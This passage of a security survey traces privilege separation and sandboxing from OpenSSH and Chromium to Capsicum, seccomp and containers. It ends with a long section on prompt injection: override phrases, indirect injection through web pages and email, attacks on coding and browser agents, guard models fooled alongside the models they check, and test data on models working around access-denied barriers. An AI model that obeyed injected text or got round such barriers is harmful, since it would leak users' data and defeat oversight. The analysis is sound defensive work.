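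7. The new child asks for a terminal. The monitor creates one and passes back a file descriptor for it, and Alice can start typing commands.

An attacker who takes over the first child cannot skip the password check, because the monitor decides whether the check succeeded. The child that runs after login has Alice's permissions, including access to her files. It has to send the monitor a request for the few operations that still require root, such as creating a terminal or signing when the two sides change their encryption keys. The file descriptor in the last step works as a capability, since it lets the child use one terminal without giving it permission to create others.

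Replacing the child was the hardest part to build. On most versions of Unix, a process without root cannot switch to another user's UID, so the server needed a new process with all of the old one's state. The monitor passes on most of this state without unpacking it, so that data corrupted by an attacker cannot harm the monitor. Compression made the transfer harder, because OpenSSH compresses each message using earlier ones and cannot restart compression mid-session. Provos and colleagues had the compression library keep its data in memory that both processes could access.

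### What the division achieved

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of source code that run with and without root, including the libraries that OpenSSH uses:

| Source of the code | Without root | With root |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | 10,360 | 3,403 |
| OpenSSL (cryptography) | 3,138 | 4,109 |
| zlib (compression) | 4,091 | 0 |
| S/Key (one-time passwords) | 0 | 879 |
| Total | 17,589 | 8,391 |

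About 32% of the code still runs as root, or 25% counting only OpenSSH's own code. Provos and colleagues inferred that two thirds of programming errors would no longer give an attacker root. Their estimate, which they called a back-of-the-envelope analysis, assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code.

They also considered five past flaws and worked out which process would have run the faulty code. Three had threatened to give root to attackers who had not logged in:

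- an integer overflow in a function that was supposed to detect attacks
- a memory error in zlib
- an error in the code for challenge-response logins

In the divided server, an attacker who exploited any of these three flaws would control only the child process in its empty directory. The other two flaws, in the code for channels and for Kerberos tickets, had let logged-in users become root, but in the divided server those users would have only the permissions of their own accounts. Some of the five flaws came to light after Provos and colleagues had built the divided server, so they could not have designed it with those flaws in mind. Inspecting OpenSSH's own code could not have revealed the zlib error.

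This containment depends on the kernel and the monitor. A flaw in OpenBSD's select system call had already let attackers run code in the kernel, and a child that could exploit such a flaw would not need the monitor's help. An attacker might also send the monitor malformed requests to try to trigger a bug there. Provos and colleagues thought the request-handling code needed especially careful inspection.

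Dividing the server barely slowed it, because the two processes exchange only short messages. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and an uncompressed transfer of 10 megabytes took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. The programmers changed about 950 of the server's 44,000 lines and wrote about 3,000 new ones. According to its README files, OpenSSH first enabled privilege separation by default and later made it mandatory.

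### Bernstein's objection

Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, not counting attacks that only put the server out of action. Ten years later he reported that nobody had found one, and raised the offer to $1,000.

The qmail server consists of several programs that run under separate accounts, and Bernstein's original documentation presented this separation as a safeguard. By 2007 he thought it had not helped at all. An attacker who took over qmail-remote could not change root's files but could steal and alter the system's outgoing mail. That would be a disaster for users, and only the absence of bugs had prevented it.

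Bernstein concluded that the principle of least privilege was "fundamentally wrong". Removing permissions might limit the damage from some holes, he argued, but it "almost never fixes the holes". His example was the DNS helper in the Netscape browser, a program that looked up the network addresses of websites. Suppose that a sandbox prevents the helper from reading the disk. An attacker who exploits a bug in the helper can still supply false addresses and divert the user's connections to his own machine. Someone has to fix the bug, with or without the sandbox. (Bernstein cited Goldberg and colleagues for this sandbox, but their paper reports tests on viewers and command shells, not on a DNS helper.)

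He wanted programmers to write fewer bugs, write less code and, above all, trust less of it. He called code untrusted if it cannot violate the user's security requirements, however badly it behaves. He explained how to achieve this for jpegtopnm, a program that converts a JPEG picture into a bitmap. The program only needs to read one stream of data, write another and use some memory. A root process can confine it with ordinary Unix tools by calling chroot on an empty directory, giving the program a UID that nothing else is using, setting its limits on new files and new processes to zero, and capping its memory.

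An attacker who takes over jpegtopnm can produce any bitmap he likes. He could have done that anyway by sending a normal picture, so the bug gains him nothing as long as the kernel and processor keep the program isolated.

### Permissions and trusted code

The sandbox for jpegtopnm also follows the principle of least privilege, which Bernstein rejected, because it leaves the program only the permissions it needs. The divided OpenSSH server serves both aims too, because taking root away from the child removed two thirds of the counted code from the part that must be correct to stop an attacker from becoming root.

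Whether code is trusted depends on the requirement, though. After Alice logs in, the child runs with her permissions, so a third person who could tamper with her connection and exploit a bug in the child could read her files. The child is therefore trusted to keep other people out of Alice's account, even though it is untrusted for the requirement that nobody may gain root through a bug in it.

The two aims differ when a program can do harm with the permissions it needs. A DNS helper with no excess privilege can still send the user to the wrong website, because supplying addresses is its job. To make it untrusted, programmers would have to redesign it so that data from one source could not change the answers for another. Unix permissions cannot express that rule, because all the data is inside one process. Bernstein made the same point about mail readers, in which a malicious message might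 exploit a bug to steal or alter other messages.

Saltzer's idea of least privilege already included redesigning a program so that each part needs fewer permissions. He objected to the Multics billing program even though it needed every permission it had. Bernstein's criticism therefore applies best to projects that trim a program's permissions without redesigning it.

He also saw little value in limiting damage. bajamircea (2025) replied in *Qmail retrospective* that an attacker who crashes a shop's website does much less harm than one who steals its customers' addresses and card numbers. The shop must fix the bug in either case, but until it finds the bug, the faulty program's permissions help determine how much an attacker can take.

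The record of qmail does not settle the argument. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, complained that Bernstein compared qmail only with Sendmail and ignored newer mail servers such as Postfix, which also consists of cooperating processes. If nobody had found a hole in qmail, its separate accounts had never had one to contain. They may have been unnecessary up to 2007, but that does not show they would have been useless. By Bernstein's account, the closest qmail came to a hole was a counter that could overflow, but the standard configuration limited the program's memory from outside, which kept the counter from growing large enough to do so.

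## Browsers, phones and cloud servers, 2008–2022

The programmers who divided OpenSSH knew exactly what a login server had to do. A web browser is harder to restrict because it runs code from every site the user visits, and users expect all of those sites to work. Phones and cloud servers pose a similar problem because they run programs that the phone makers and cloud providers have never seen.

### Chromium's two parts

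In 2008, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran in a single protection domain, so an attacker who exploited a memory error in either browser usually gained all of the user's permissions. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, described Chromium, on which Google Chrome is built, as a browser with two main parts. All three worked for Google at the time.

The *rendering engine* reads web pages, runs their JavaScript and decodes their images. It has about a million lines of code, including the parts where earlier browsers had most of their flaws, so Chromium runs it in a sandbox. The *browser kernel*, which is separate from the operating system's kernel, runs with the user's permissions. It uses the network, manages the windows, and stores passwords and cookies (the data a site uses to recognise a logged-in user).

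The browser kernel fetches a page and passes it to the engine, which draws it in memory and returns a bitmap. The browser kernel copies the bitmap to the screen without interpreting the page. It sends even the small icon beside a site's address to an engine for decoding. It passes keystrokes to the engine only when the user is typing in the page, so a compromised engine cannot record what she types elsewhere.

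Web mail needs to upload files, but a sandboxed engine cannot open them. When the user clicks the upload button, the browser kernel displays the file picker and treats her choice as permission for that engine to upload that file until the engine exits. She sees no separate permission prompt, and the engine cannot upload a file she did not choose.

On Windows, the engine ran with a restricted security token, which failed almost every access check. But the FAT32 file system, common on USB sticks, has no access control lists to check, so a compromised engine could read or change files on a stick that used it. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all of the user's permissions, because restricting them would have broken existing sites.

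### How many flaws the division would contain

To test the design, Barth and colleagues took the 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and asked which part of Chromium each would have been in. The table shows the 54 flaws that let an attacker run his own code.

| Browser | In the browser kernel | In the rendering engine | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
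| Internet Explorer | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Firefox | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| Safari | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 38 | 5 |

The sandbox would have confined the attacker in 38 of the 54 cases (70%). Sandboxing more of the browser would have helped little, because eight of the 11 flaws in the browser kernel came from passing unchecked input to system calls that the browser had to make anyway.

The percentage is only a rough guide. A single Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs, and the count holds only if the attacker has no second flaw for escaping the sandbox. It also covers only protection of the user's files, which was the design's aim, and not protection of one website's data from another.

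A bug that the team found before Chrome's first beta release shows the difference. XML documents can include text from other addresses, and a library in the engine followed such references without checking them. A malicious page could therefore request the user's password file or a page from her bank. The browser kernel blocked the request for the file but fetched the bank's page, because web pages routinely load material from other sites.

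The browser's *same-origin policy* stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. In Chromium, the engine enforced this policy itself, so an attacker who took over an engine could obtain every site's cookies and all the saved passwords.

### Reading memory through the processor

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that read memory without exploiting a browser bug. They rely on speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by predicting the result of a check and continuing before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but its cache, a small and fast memory, may still hold data it loaded in the meantime.

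Suppose that one process holds an attacker's page and a bank's page. The attacker's script has an array of 16 numbers, and the browser checks that each index is below 16 before reading the array. One form of Spectre works as follows:

1. The script reads the array many times with valid indexes, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed.
2. It then uses an index far beyond the end of the array. The processor runs ahead and reads a byte of the bank's page, whose value is 83.
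3. Still running ahead, the processor uses this value to choose one of 256 other memory locations, numbered from 0, and loads location 83 into the cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results. Location 83 remains in the cache.
5. The script times a read from each of the 256 locations. Location 83 is the fastest, so the secret byte is 83.

This is a *side channel*. Unlike a covert channel, it does not need a program that is trying to send the data.

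Browser makers first made their clocks less precise, rounding times to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that an attacker could build another clock or amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock could detect it. Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block speculative reads. This slowed some programs by up to 15%, and researchers kept finding variants that the compilers missed.

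Chrome's developers instead assumed that a script might read anything in its own process, so they moved other sites' data out of that process. They had begun this work years before Spectre made it urgent, as a defence against bugs in the browser engine.

### One process for each site

With site isolation, each engine process may hold pages from only one site. If a newspaper's page has a frame containing another company's advertisement, Chrome draws the two in different processes. The newspaper's process has only a *proxy* for the advertisement's frame. When a script on the newspaper's page sends a message to the frame, the proxy passes it to the browser process (the later name for the browser kernel), which delivers it to the advertisement's process.

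The browser process also checks each engine's requests against the site that engine is showing, so the newspaper's engine cannot get the bank's cookies. In the earlier design it could, because every engine had the permissions of every site.

Some cross-site data still has to enter an engine, because ordinary pages load images and scripts from other sites. Chrome blocks cross-site HTML, XML and JSON, the formats most likely to hold private data. Many servers label their files wrongly, so Chrome inspects the contents to confirm the format before blocking a response. Relying on the labels alone would block 20% of responses, and inspection reduces this to less than 1%.

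Reis and colleagues measured the cost among Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018:

| | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Engine processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page starts to appear, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

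Chrome hides most of the delay from starting a process by doing so while it waits for the network. The delay is more noticeable when a user goes back to an earlier page, because that often needs no network request.

In the six months after site isolation launched, Chrome's developers received two reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy, down from nine in the previous six months. Site isolation contained both bugs, but it does not stop attacks that read the memory of another process or the operating system's kernel. Those attacks need fixes in the processor and the operating system, which the browser now relies on more to keep processes isolated.

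Chrome 67 turned site isolation on for all sites on desktop computers. On Android, Chrome 77 applied it only to sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla was starting to introduce its own version in Firefox. Mozilla had concluded that only separate processes could give the necessary protection.

### Capabilities on Unix

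Chromium's developers had to build a different sandbox for each operating system. The Windows version took about 22,000 lines of code, mostly to forward blocked system calls to a trusted process. Watson, Anderson and colleagues proposed in *Capsicum* (2010) to make sandboxing easier by adding capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix.

A Unix file descriptor works much like a capability, but it permits too much. A program that has opened a file only for reading may still be able to change the file's permissions through the descriptor. Capsicum attaches a list of allowed operations to each descriptor, chosen from about 60. A program can shorten the list but not extend it.

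The second part is *capability mode*, which a process enters with the system call cap_enter and can never leave. In this mode, it cannot use names shared across the machine, such as file paths, process numbers or network addresses. It can use only descriptors that it already holds, receives from other processes or derives from these. If it holds a descriptor for the directory /lib, it can open libc.so.7 inside that directory, but a request for ../etc/passwd fails. This restriction removes the kind of ambient authority that Hardy's compiler misused. Unlike chroot, capability mode does not require root.

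One example is tcpdump, a program that captures network traffic and prints it as text. Its code for interpreting packets has a long history of flaws. The program first opens the capture device, then repeatedly reads and prints packets. Watson and colleagues added a two-line call to cap_enter between these stages, so an attacker who sends a malicious packet can no longer make tcpdump open the user's files.

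They then listed the descriptors that tcpdump still held and found that it could read from the user's terminal, including her key presses. They removed this permission with a few more lines of code. By tracing the program, they also found that tcpdump could no longer look up machine names. The library it used for this opened a configuration file on the first lookup, which came after cap_enter, so the library could not open the file. They moved the lookups to a separate process.

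Dividing a program takes more work. For the file compression program gzip, Watson and colleagues left the file-opening code outside the sandbox and passed one input and one output descriptor to the compression code inside. This added 409 lines of code, or about 16%, and made each run 2.4 milliseconds slower. At first the divided program seemed faster than the original because they had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level into the sandbox.

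Chromium needed only about 100 new lines of code to use Capsicum, but its developers had already divided the browser into separate processes. The count therefore excludes most of the work that a new program would require.

### Filtering system calls on Linux

Linux's seccomp facility originally allowed a process to do little more than read and write files it had already opened. A later version lets a process give the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs at every system call the process makes. The filter can allow the call, make it fail or kill the process, depending on the call's number and arguments.

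A system call to open a file passes the address in memory where the file's name is stored, and the filter is not allowed to follow that address to read the name. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that a program could otherwise change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. Filters like Janus were exposed to this attack. The restriction prevents it, but also means that a filter can only allow or forbid opening files in general. It cannot let a photo tool open pictures while denying it access to mail.

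Whoever writes a filter must also know every system call that can perform the operation they want to block. Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, gives the example of a filter that blocks open but allows openat, which can do the same job. Anderson helped design Capsicum and argues for it, but the Linux kernel documentation supports his view that filters are not enough: "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

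Filters also reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can attack. If an image decoder doesn't need to open network connections, a filter can block the system calls that open them, so an attacker who controls the decoder can't exploit bugs in those calls. A program can benefit from both Capsicum, which limits the objects it can use, and seccomp, which limits the system calls it can make.

OpenBSD's pledge call makes filters easier to write by grouping system calls into categories. The wpath category, for example, lets a program open files for writing. As Anderson points out, a program that needs to write one private file must request wpath, and can then write to any file the user can write to.

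### Sharing a cloud server

Linux can confine a program further by giving it its own *namespaces*, separate views of the file system, the network and the list of processes. A *container* combines namespaces with limits on memory and processor time, and usually a seccomp filter. A customer's program inside a container appears to have its own machine.

All the containers on a server still share one Linux kernel, which has more than 300 system calls. If the filter allows a call that has a serious bug, one customer may be able to take over the kernel and reach every other customer's data. In 2018, Google and Amazon each released a system that puts another kernel between the customer and the shared one.

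Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel. It intercepts system calls from the customer's code and handles them itself, making a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. Amazon's Firecracker starts a small virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. The processor's virtualisation hardware isolates that machine from the rest of the server, and Firecracker supplies only a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card.

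| | What the customer's program can attack first | What separates customers after that | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The shared Linux kernel, through the calls its filter allows | Nothing, if the kernel fails | Very little; it starts about as fast as an ordinary process |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | The shared kernel, through fewer calls | Slower system calls, and some programs do not run |
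| Firecracker | Its private copy of Linux | Firecracker, the virtualisation code in the shared kernel, and the processor | Booting a kernel, usually in a fraction of a second, and the memory to hold it |

gVisor's slower system calls have little effect on a program that mostly calculates, but they may greatly slow one that constantly opens small files. Firecracker adds delay mainly at startup, which matters most for a job that runs for less than a second. In all three, customers may share a processor, so side channels remain a danger.

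A cloud provider can use any of these without knowing what a customer's program does, because the boundary surrounds everything that belongs to one customer. This protects customers from each other, but a customer's own image decoder can still read her whole database if both are in the same container.

### Android's declared permissions

Phones need to restrict individual apps within one person's account. Android does this by running each app under its own Unix user ID, a mechanism originally used to separate people. By default, an app can read only its own files, and its developer must declare a permission for anything more, such as access to the camera or contacts.

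*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) studied Android 2.2, which listed an app's permissions when the user installed it. The user could accept them all or cancel the installation. There were 134 permissions at three levels. An app with "normal" permissions could annoy the user, for example by changing the wallpaper, while one with "dangerous" permissions could cost the user money or reveal private data. The third level covered powers such as deleting other apps, and in practice only apps that came with the phone could get it.

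Felt and colleagues built a tool, Stowaway, to check whether developers requested more permissions than their apps used. It finds the Android functions an app calls and looks up which permissions those functions require. Android's documentation listed the requirements for only 78 functions, so the team modified Android to record every permission check and ran automatically generated tests on 85% of the functions available to apps. They found 1,259 functions that required permissions and six errors in the documentation.

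They then ran Stowaway on 940 apps from the Android Market. About a third requested permissions they did not use. More than half of these had one extra permission, and only 6% had more than four. Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to follow least privilege but confused about which permissions to request. A developer whose app failed might add permissions until it worked, and nothing would prompt them to remove the unnecessary ones.

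Stowaway compares an app's permissions with its code, not with the user's task. If a torch app copies the user's contacts to an advertiser, it uses the permission to read contacts, so Stowaway would not count that permission as excessive. The permissions were also broad, so a weather app that needed only one server had to request access to the whole internet.

Only the user could judge whether a torch app should read her contacts, so Android listed each app's permissions at installation to help her decide. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether users noticed and understood these warnings and how they responded, questions that have returned with approval prompts for AI agents. Android's design made the decision difficult because users had to make it before using the app, could not refuse one permission and keep the rest, and saw warnings from a third of apps about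 permissions those apps did not need. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running, so users can refuse one and still use the app.

### Knowing what a program needs

In these years, ways to restrict programs improved faster than ways to work out what access a program needs. By 2010, a FreeBSD programmer could restrict a process to a handful of open files with a few lines of code, but finding out which files it required still took trial and error. Watson and colleagues recommended running the program, tracing what it tried to use and looking for failures. Linux's system-call filters have a mode for the same purpose that allows a call and records it.

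A trace records only what happened during the test. If nobody looks up a machine's name while testing tcpdump, the missing configuration file goes unnoticed until a user needs it. A trace also records actions the program doesn't need to take. From its trace, tcpdump appeared to need a configuration file and a network connection, but a redesign removed both needs.

When a precise policy is hard to write, people tend to write a broad one. Watson and colleagues found that an SELinux policy for Chromium on Linux put all the browser's sandboxes in one domain, where they might interfere with each other, and let them read every file in the system's configuration directory. SELinux could have enforced much finer distinctions.

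Chromium's file picker avoids this difficulty for uploads because the user's choice identifies the file the site needs. Watson and colleagues saw file pickers and drag-and-drop as promising ways to grant capabilities in general. But a user cannot choose a library's configuration file this way, because she doesn't know the program needs it.

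## Language models as the restricted component, 2022–2026

Watson and colleagues could tailor a sandbox to tcpdump by tracing what it did, because tcpdump does the same job every time it runs. By 2022, developers were building products on language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, and a sentence in the input can change which task such a model performs.

### Prompt injection

Programs that used GPT-3 typically combined the developer's instruction and the user's text into a single prompt. A translation service, for example, would put an instruction to translate from English to French before the user's text. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that when a user typed an order to ignore the directions above and produce some other sentence, GPT-3 produced that sentence. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named this *prompt injection*, after SQL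 injection.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in the name that a visitor types, the visitor can instead type text containing a second command that deletes the table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models. One OpenAI model already accepted the instruction and the input in separate fields, but attackers could still inject instructions through the input. In April 2023 he added that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models were built at the time.

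Mixing commands with data is a much older mistake than language models. Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to whistling control tones into a telephone, which worked while the network carried its commands on the same channel as callers' voices. In the 1980s, a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working.

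In early prompt injection attacks, the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described *indirect* prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. They found that text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page beside it, even if the user couldn't see the text. They also warned that an email containing such instructions could spread like a computer worm by making an assistant send copies of it to other people.

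### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

Ordinary computers separate instructions from data in hardware. The operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so an attacker who writes bytes into memory cannot run them directly.

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email are all in this sequence, and the model uses all of it to predict the next token. In 2025, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. (He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.)

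Developers can put marks around the email to show that it is data, and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This makes attacks harder, but even marks that an attacker cannot forge only influence the model's calculation. No separate mechanism stops the text between the marks from influencing it too.

A proper boundary is also hard to define exactly. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined separation for models that answer a single prompt, and gave a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that separation would be enough. An agent that follows no instructions from a web page still has to use the page's contents, so a false statement there can lead it to send the wrong file or pay the wrong account. A bad example in a tool's documentation can mislead an agent in the same way.

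How much prompt injection weakens the older guarantees depends on the model's role. Designers can use the model as a confined program, as a deputy that acts with its user's permissions, or as a guard that decides what to allow. This classification is not standard, and the same model may have more than one of these roles.

### The model as a confined program

Lampson's confinement rules do not depend on the program being predictable, so they apply to a language model as they do to any other program. Confinement also still has its old weaknesses, including kernel bugs and covert channels.

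A confined model can be untrusted in Bernstein's sense. Suppose a model translates a document for its writer, in a sandbox that contains nothing else. If the writer injects instructions, he spoils only his own translation. But if someone else relies on the translation, he can use injected instructions to mislead her even though the model stays in the sandbox.

A model differs from most programs in how it responds to a refusal. A photo decoder that cannot open a file usually reports an error and stops, but a model may look for another way to finish its task, even if nobody has attacked it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated office tasks in which a model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The barriers were mostly low-stakes,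 and OpenAI ran the tests without its outer safeguards. Still, a gap in a sandbox policy is more likely to matter when the confined program is a model, because a model may find gaps that an uncompromised photo decoder never would.

### The model as a deputy

An agent that can read mail, search files and send messages usually acts with its user's permissions. Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy when a user gave it the name of the billing file. Any text an agent reads can make it a confused deputy, including text from people with no account on the system.

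Capabilities would have protected the billing file, but they help less here because the user legitimately gives the agent access to her contacts and mail, and the stranger who sends a malicious email supplies only text. Miller, Yee and Shapiro had already noted that a program holding many capabilities must keep track of what each one is for. A model does this only as reliably as it distinguishes its user's wishes from the rest of the prompt. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

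He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Similarly, the Multics processor checked an address supplied by a program in an outer ring as if that program were making the access. The rule is safe but severely limits what an agent can do. An agent that has just read a stranger's meeting request could no longer look at its user's calendar, because the stranger cannot.

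Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, the code editor Cursor and the coding agent Devin. They judged that all 11 violated secure information flow. Typically, text from an unknown source directed the agent's actions, and private data then went to someone who should not have had it. According to their descriptions:

- Six of the attacks also violated least privilege. Claude Code, for example, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown machines, but mistakenly exempted one.
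- Four violated complete mediation, because some input, output or action escaped a check.
- Three involved tampering with the trusted computing base. One coding agent could edit the settings file that determined which commands it could run without approval.

The team picked these cases to illustrate different kinds of attack, so the counts do not show how common each failure is. But the team did not blame excess permissions in five of the 11 cases. One of those five attacks used a browser agent that could reach a website where its user was already logged in. Many useful tasks require that access, and least privilege cannot remove a permission that the task needs.

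### The model as a guard

Some products use a model to decide what another model may do. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it classifies as unsafe. This puts the second model in the trusted computing base, so the policy is enforced only probabilistically. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to protecting memory with a hardware bit that works only most of the time.

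Suppose that a guard wrongly allows 1% of forbidden requests and that its errors are independent. The probability that it blocks all of n requests is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 63% for 100 requests and 95% for 300. The table compares this guard with two better ones.

| Forbidden requests wrongly allowed | At least one success in 100 tries | In 300 tries | In 10,000 tries |
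|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 63% |

If the guard fails one-tenth as often, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many tries before one is likely to succeed. This helps a lot if each try takes time or risks exposing the attacker, but much less if the attacker can automate thousands of tries.

Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely. Nobody can analyse a large language model that way, so an organisation that uses one as a guard has to rely on test results.

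### When failures are not independent

In tests, repeated attempts often succeed at a lower rate than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, about 38% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries, but only 20.0% did. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If those attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

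A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. For example, a guard that always fails in one situation out of 100 and never fails in the other 99 has an average failure rate of 1%. Repeated attempts don't help an attacker in one of the 99 safe situations, but an attacker who finds the weak one succeeds every time.

Real attackers look for that situation. They can practise on their own copy of a product and use only the attack that worked, so the victim's guard may face just one attempt. The average failure rate is a poor guide to that attempt, because the attackers did not pick it at random. They can also reuse it, and Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

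A second guard helps less when it tends to make the same errors as the first. If each guard wrongly allows 1% of forbidden requests and their errors are independent, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If the second guard allows half of the requests that the first wrongly allows, one in 200 gets past both. If both guards always make the same errors, the second adds nothing.

Two guards built on one model are likely to share weaknesses. Willison reproduced an early example by Marco Buono, in which the same text contained instructions for a translating model to output something else and for the model checking for injections to report none. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended requiring two keys so that no single deception would be enough, but here a single deception could work on both the translator and the checker. Using models from different companies may not fix this, because some attacks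 transfer well between models. The benchmark in Anthropic's system card consists of 1,130 attacks selected for this property.

Anthropic uses two checks. One inspects text coming into the model for signs of injection, and the other, available in some products, inspects the actions the model tries to take. An attack that gets past the first still has to produce an action that the second will allow. This is a better design than checking the same thing twice, but only testing both checks together can show how often both fail. Pairing a model with an ordinary permission check has a clearer advantage because the permission check, though it may have bugs, does not base its decision on how an email is worded.

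### Rules for an agent's task

Christodorescu and colleagues identify four difficulties in applying established security principles to agents: the trusted computing base is probabilistic, policies depend on the task, the security boundary is fuzzy, and agents need to follow new instructions as they work.

In one example of the policy problem, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The issue is an entry in GitLab, a website where programmers manage their projects. Least privilege would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but would give it no access to the rest of GitLab or to anything else in the user's browser session.

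A developer could not have written this policy in advance because it depends on the user's request. She may then ask the agent to summarise the same issue, which requires reading all of it but no longer requires write access. The system could erase the agent's memory of the first task and work out a new policy from the new request alone, which is secure but loses everything the agent has learned. If the system keeps the memory, it has to choose the new permissions while the prompt still contains text from the issue that a stranger may have written.

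The security boundary is fuzzy because it is unclear where to check the agent's actions. A browser agent may work by clicking on the screen and pressing keys. A rule about clicks at particular coordinates is useless, because the same click might post a comment or delete a project. Linux's system-call filters have a similar limitation, since they can detect that a program is trying to open a file but not which one. Checking the messages the browser sends to the website is more informative, because these show whether the agent is posting or deleting, but somebody then has to know what each website's messages mean.

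The remaining difficulty is that agents are useful partly because they act on what they read. An agent summarising issue 745 might find that the issue depends on another and read that one too. The user would probably be pleased, although text on the page prompted the change of plan. A malicious comment can change the plan in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes from malicious ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

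Web browsers have a comparable problem with scripts that a page loads from elsewhere, but they can usually tell which address a script came from, and they enforce limits such as the same-origin policy. Agents often lack reliable information about where an instruction came from, and nothing inside the model enforces a limit on it. One partial remedy is to train the model to rank its sources, with the developer's instructions first, the user's next and text from tools last. The model must still recognise instructions and apply the ranking correctly.

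### Training models to resist

Training is still useful. Developers have greatly reduced the success of known attacks, as the results on Gray Swan's benchmark show. Anthropic and OpenAI used different sets of attacks, so the table lists their results separately.

| Model | Attack set | Success in one try | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
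| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | not given | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one set of attacks and 27.0% on the other. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. The improvement from one model to the next within each set is therefore more informative than a comparison of Opus 5 with Astra.

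OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker. In the company's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

The best argument for training is that it can prevent harm that permissions cannot. If a user asks an agent to summarise her mail, the agent needs permission to read it and write a summary. An injected instruction in an email could make the summary false without requiring any further permission, so a sandbox would not stop it, but a more resistant model might. Training also helps when nobody is attacking. OpenAI gave models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Without a policy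 telling the model when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra.

Resistance can also make attackers easier to catch. David C expects an attacker to need several attempts to refine an attack, so he advises developers to log failed tool calls and investigate them. This works only if the attacker makes those attempts on the system that keeps the logs.

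### What a measured rate can promise

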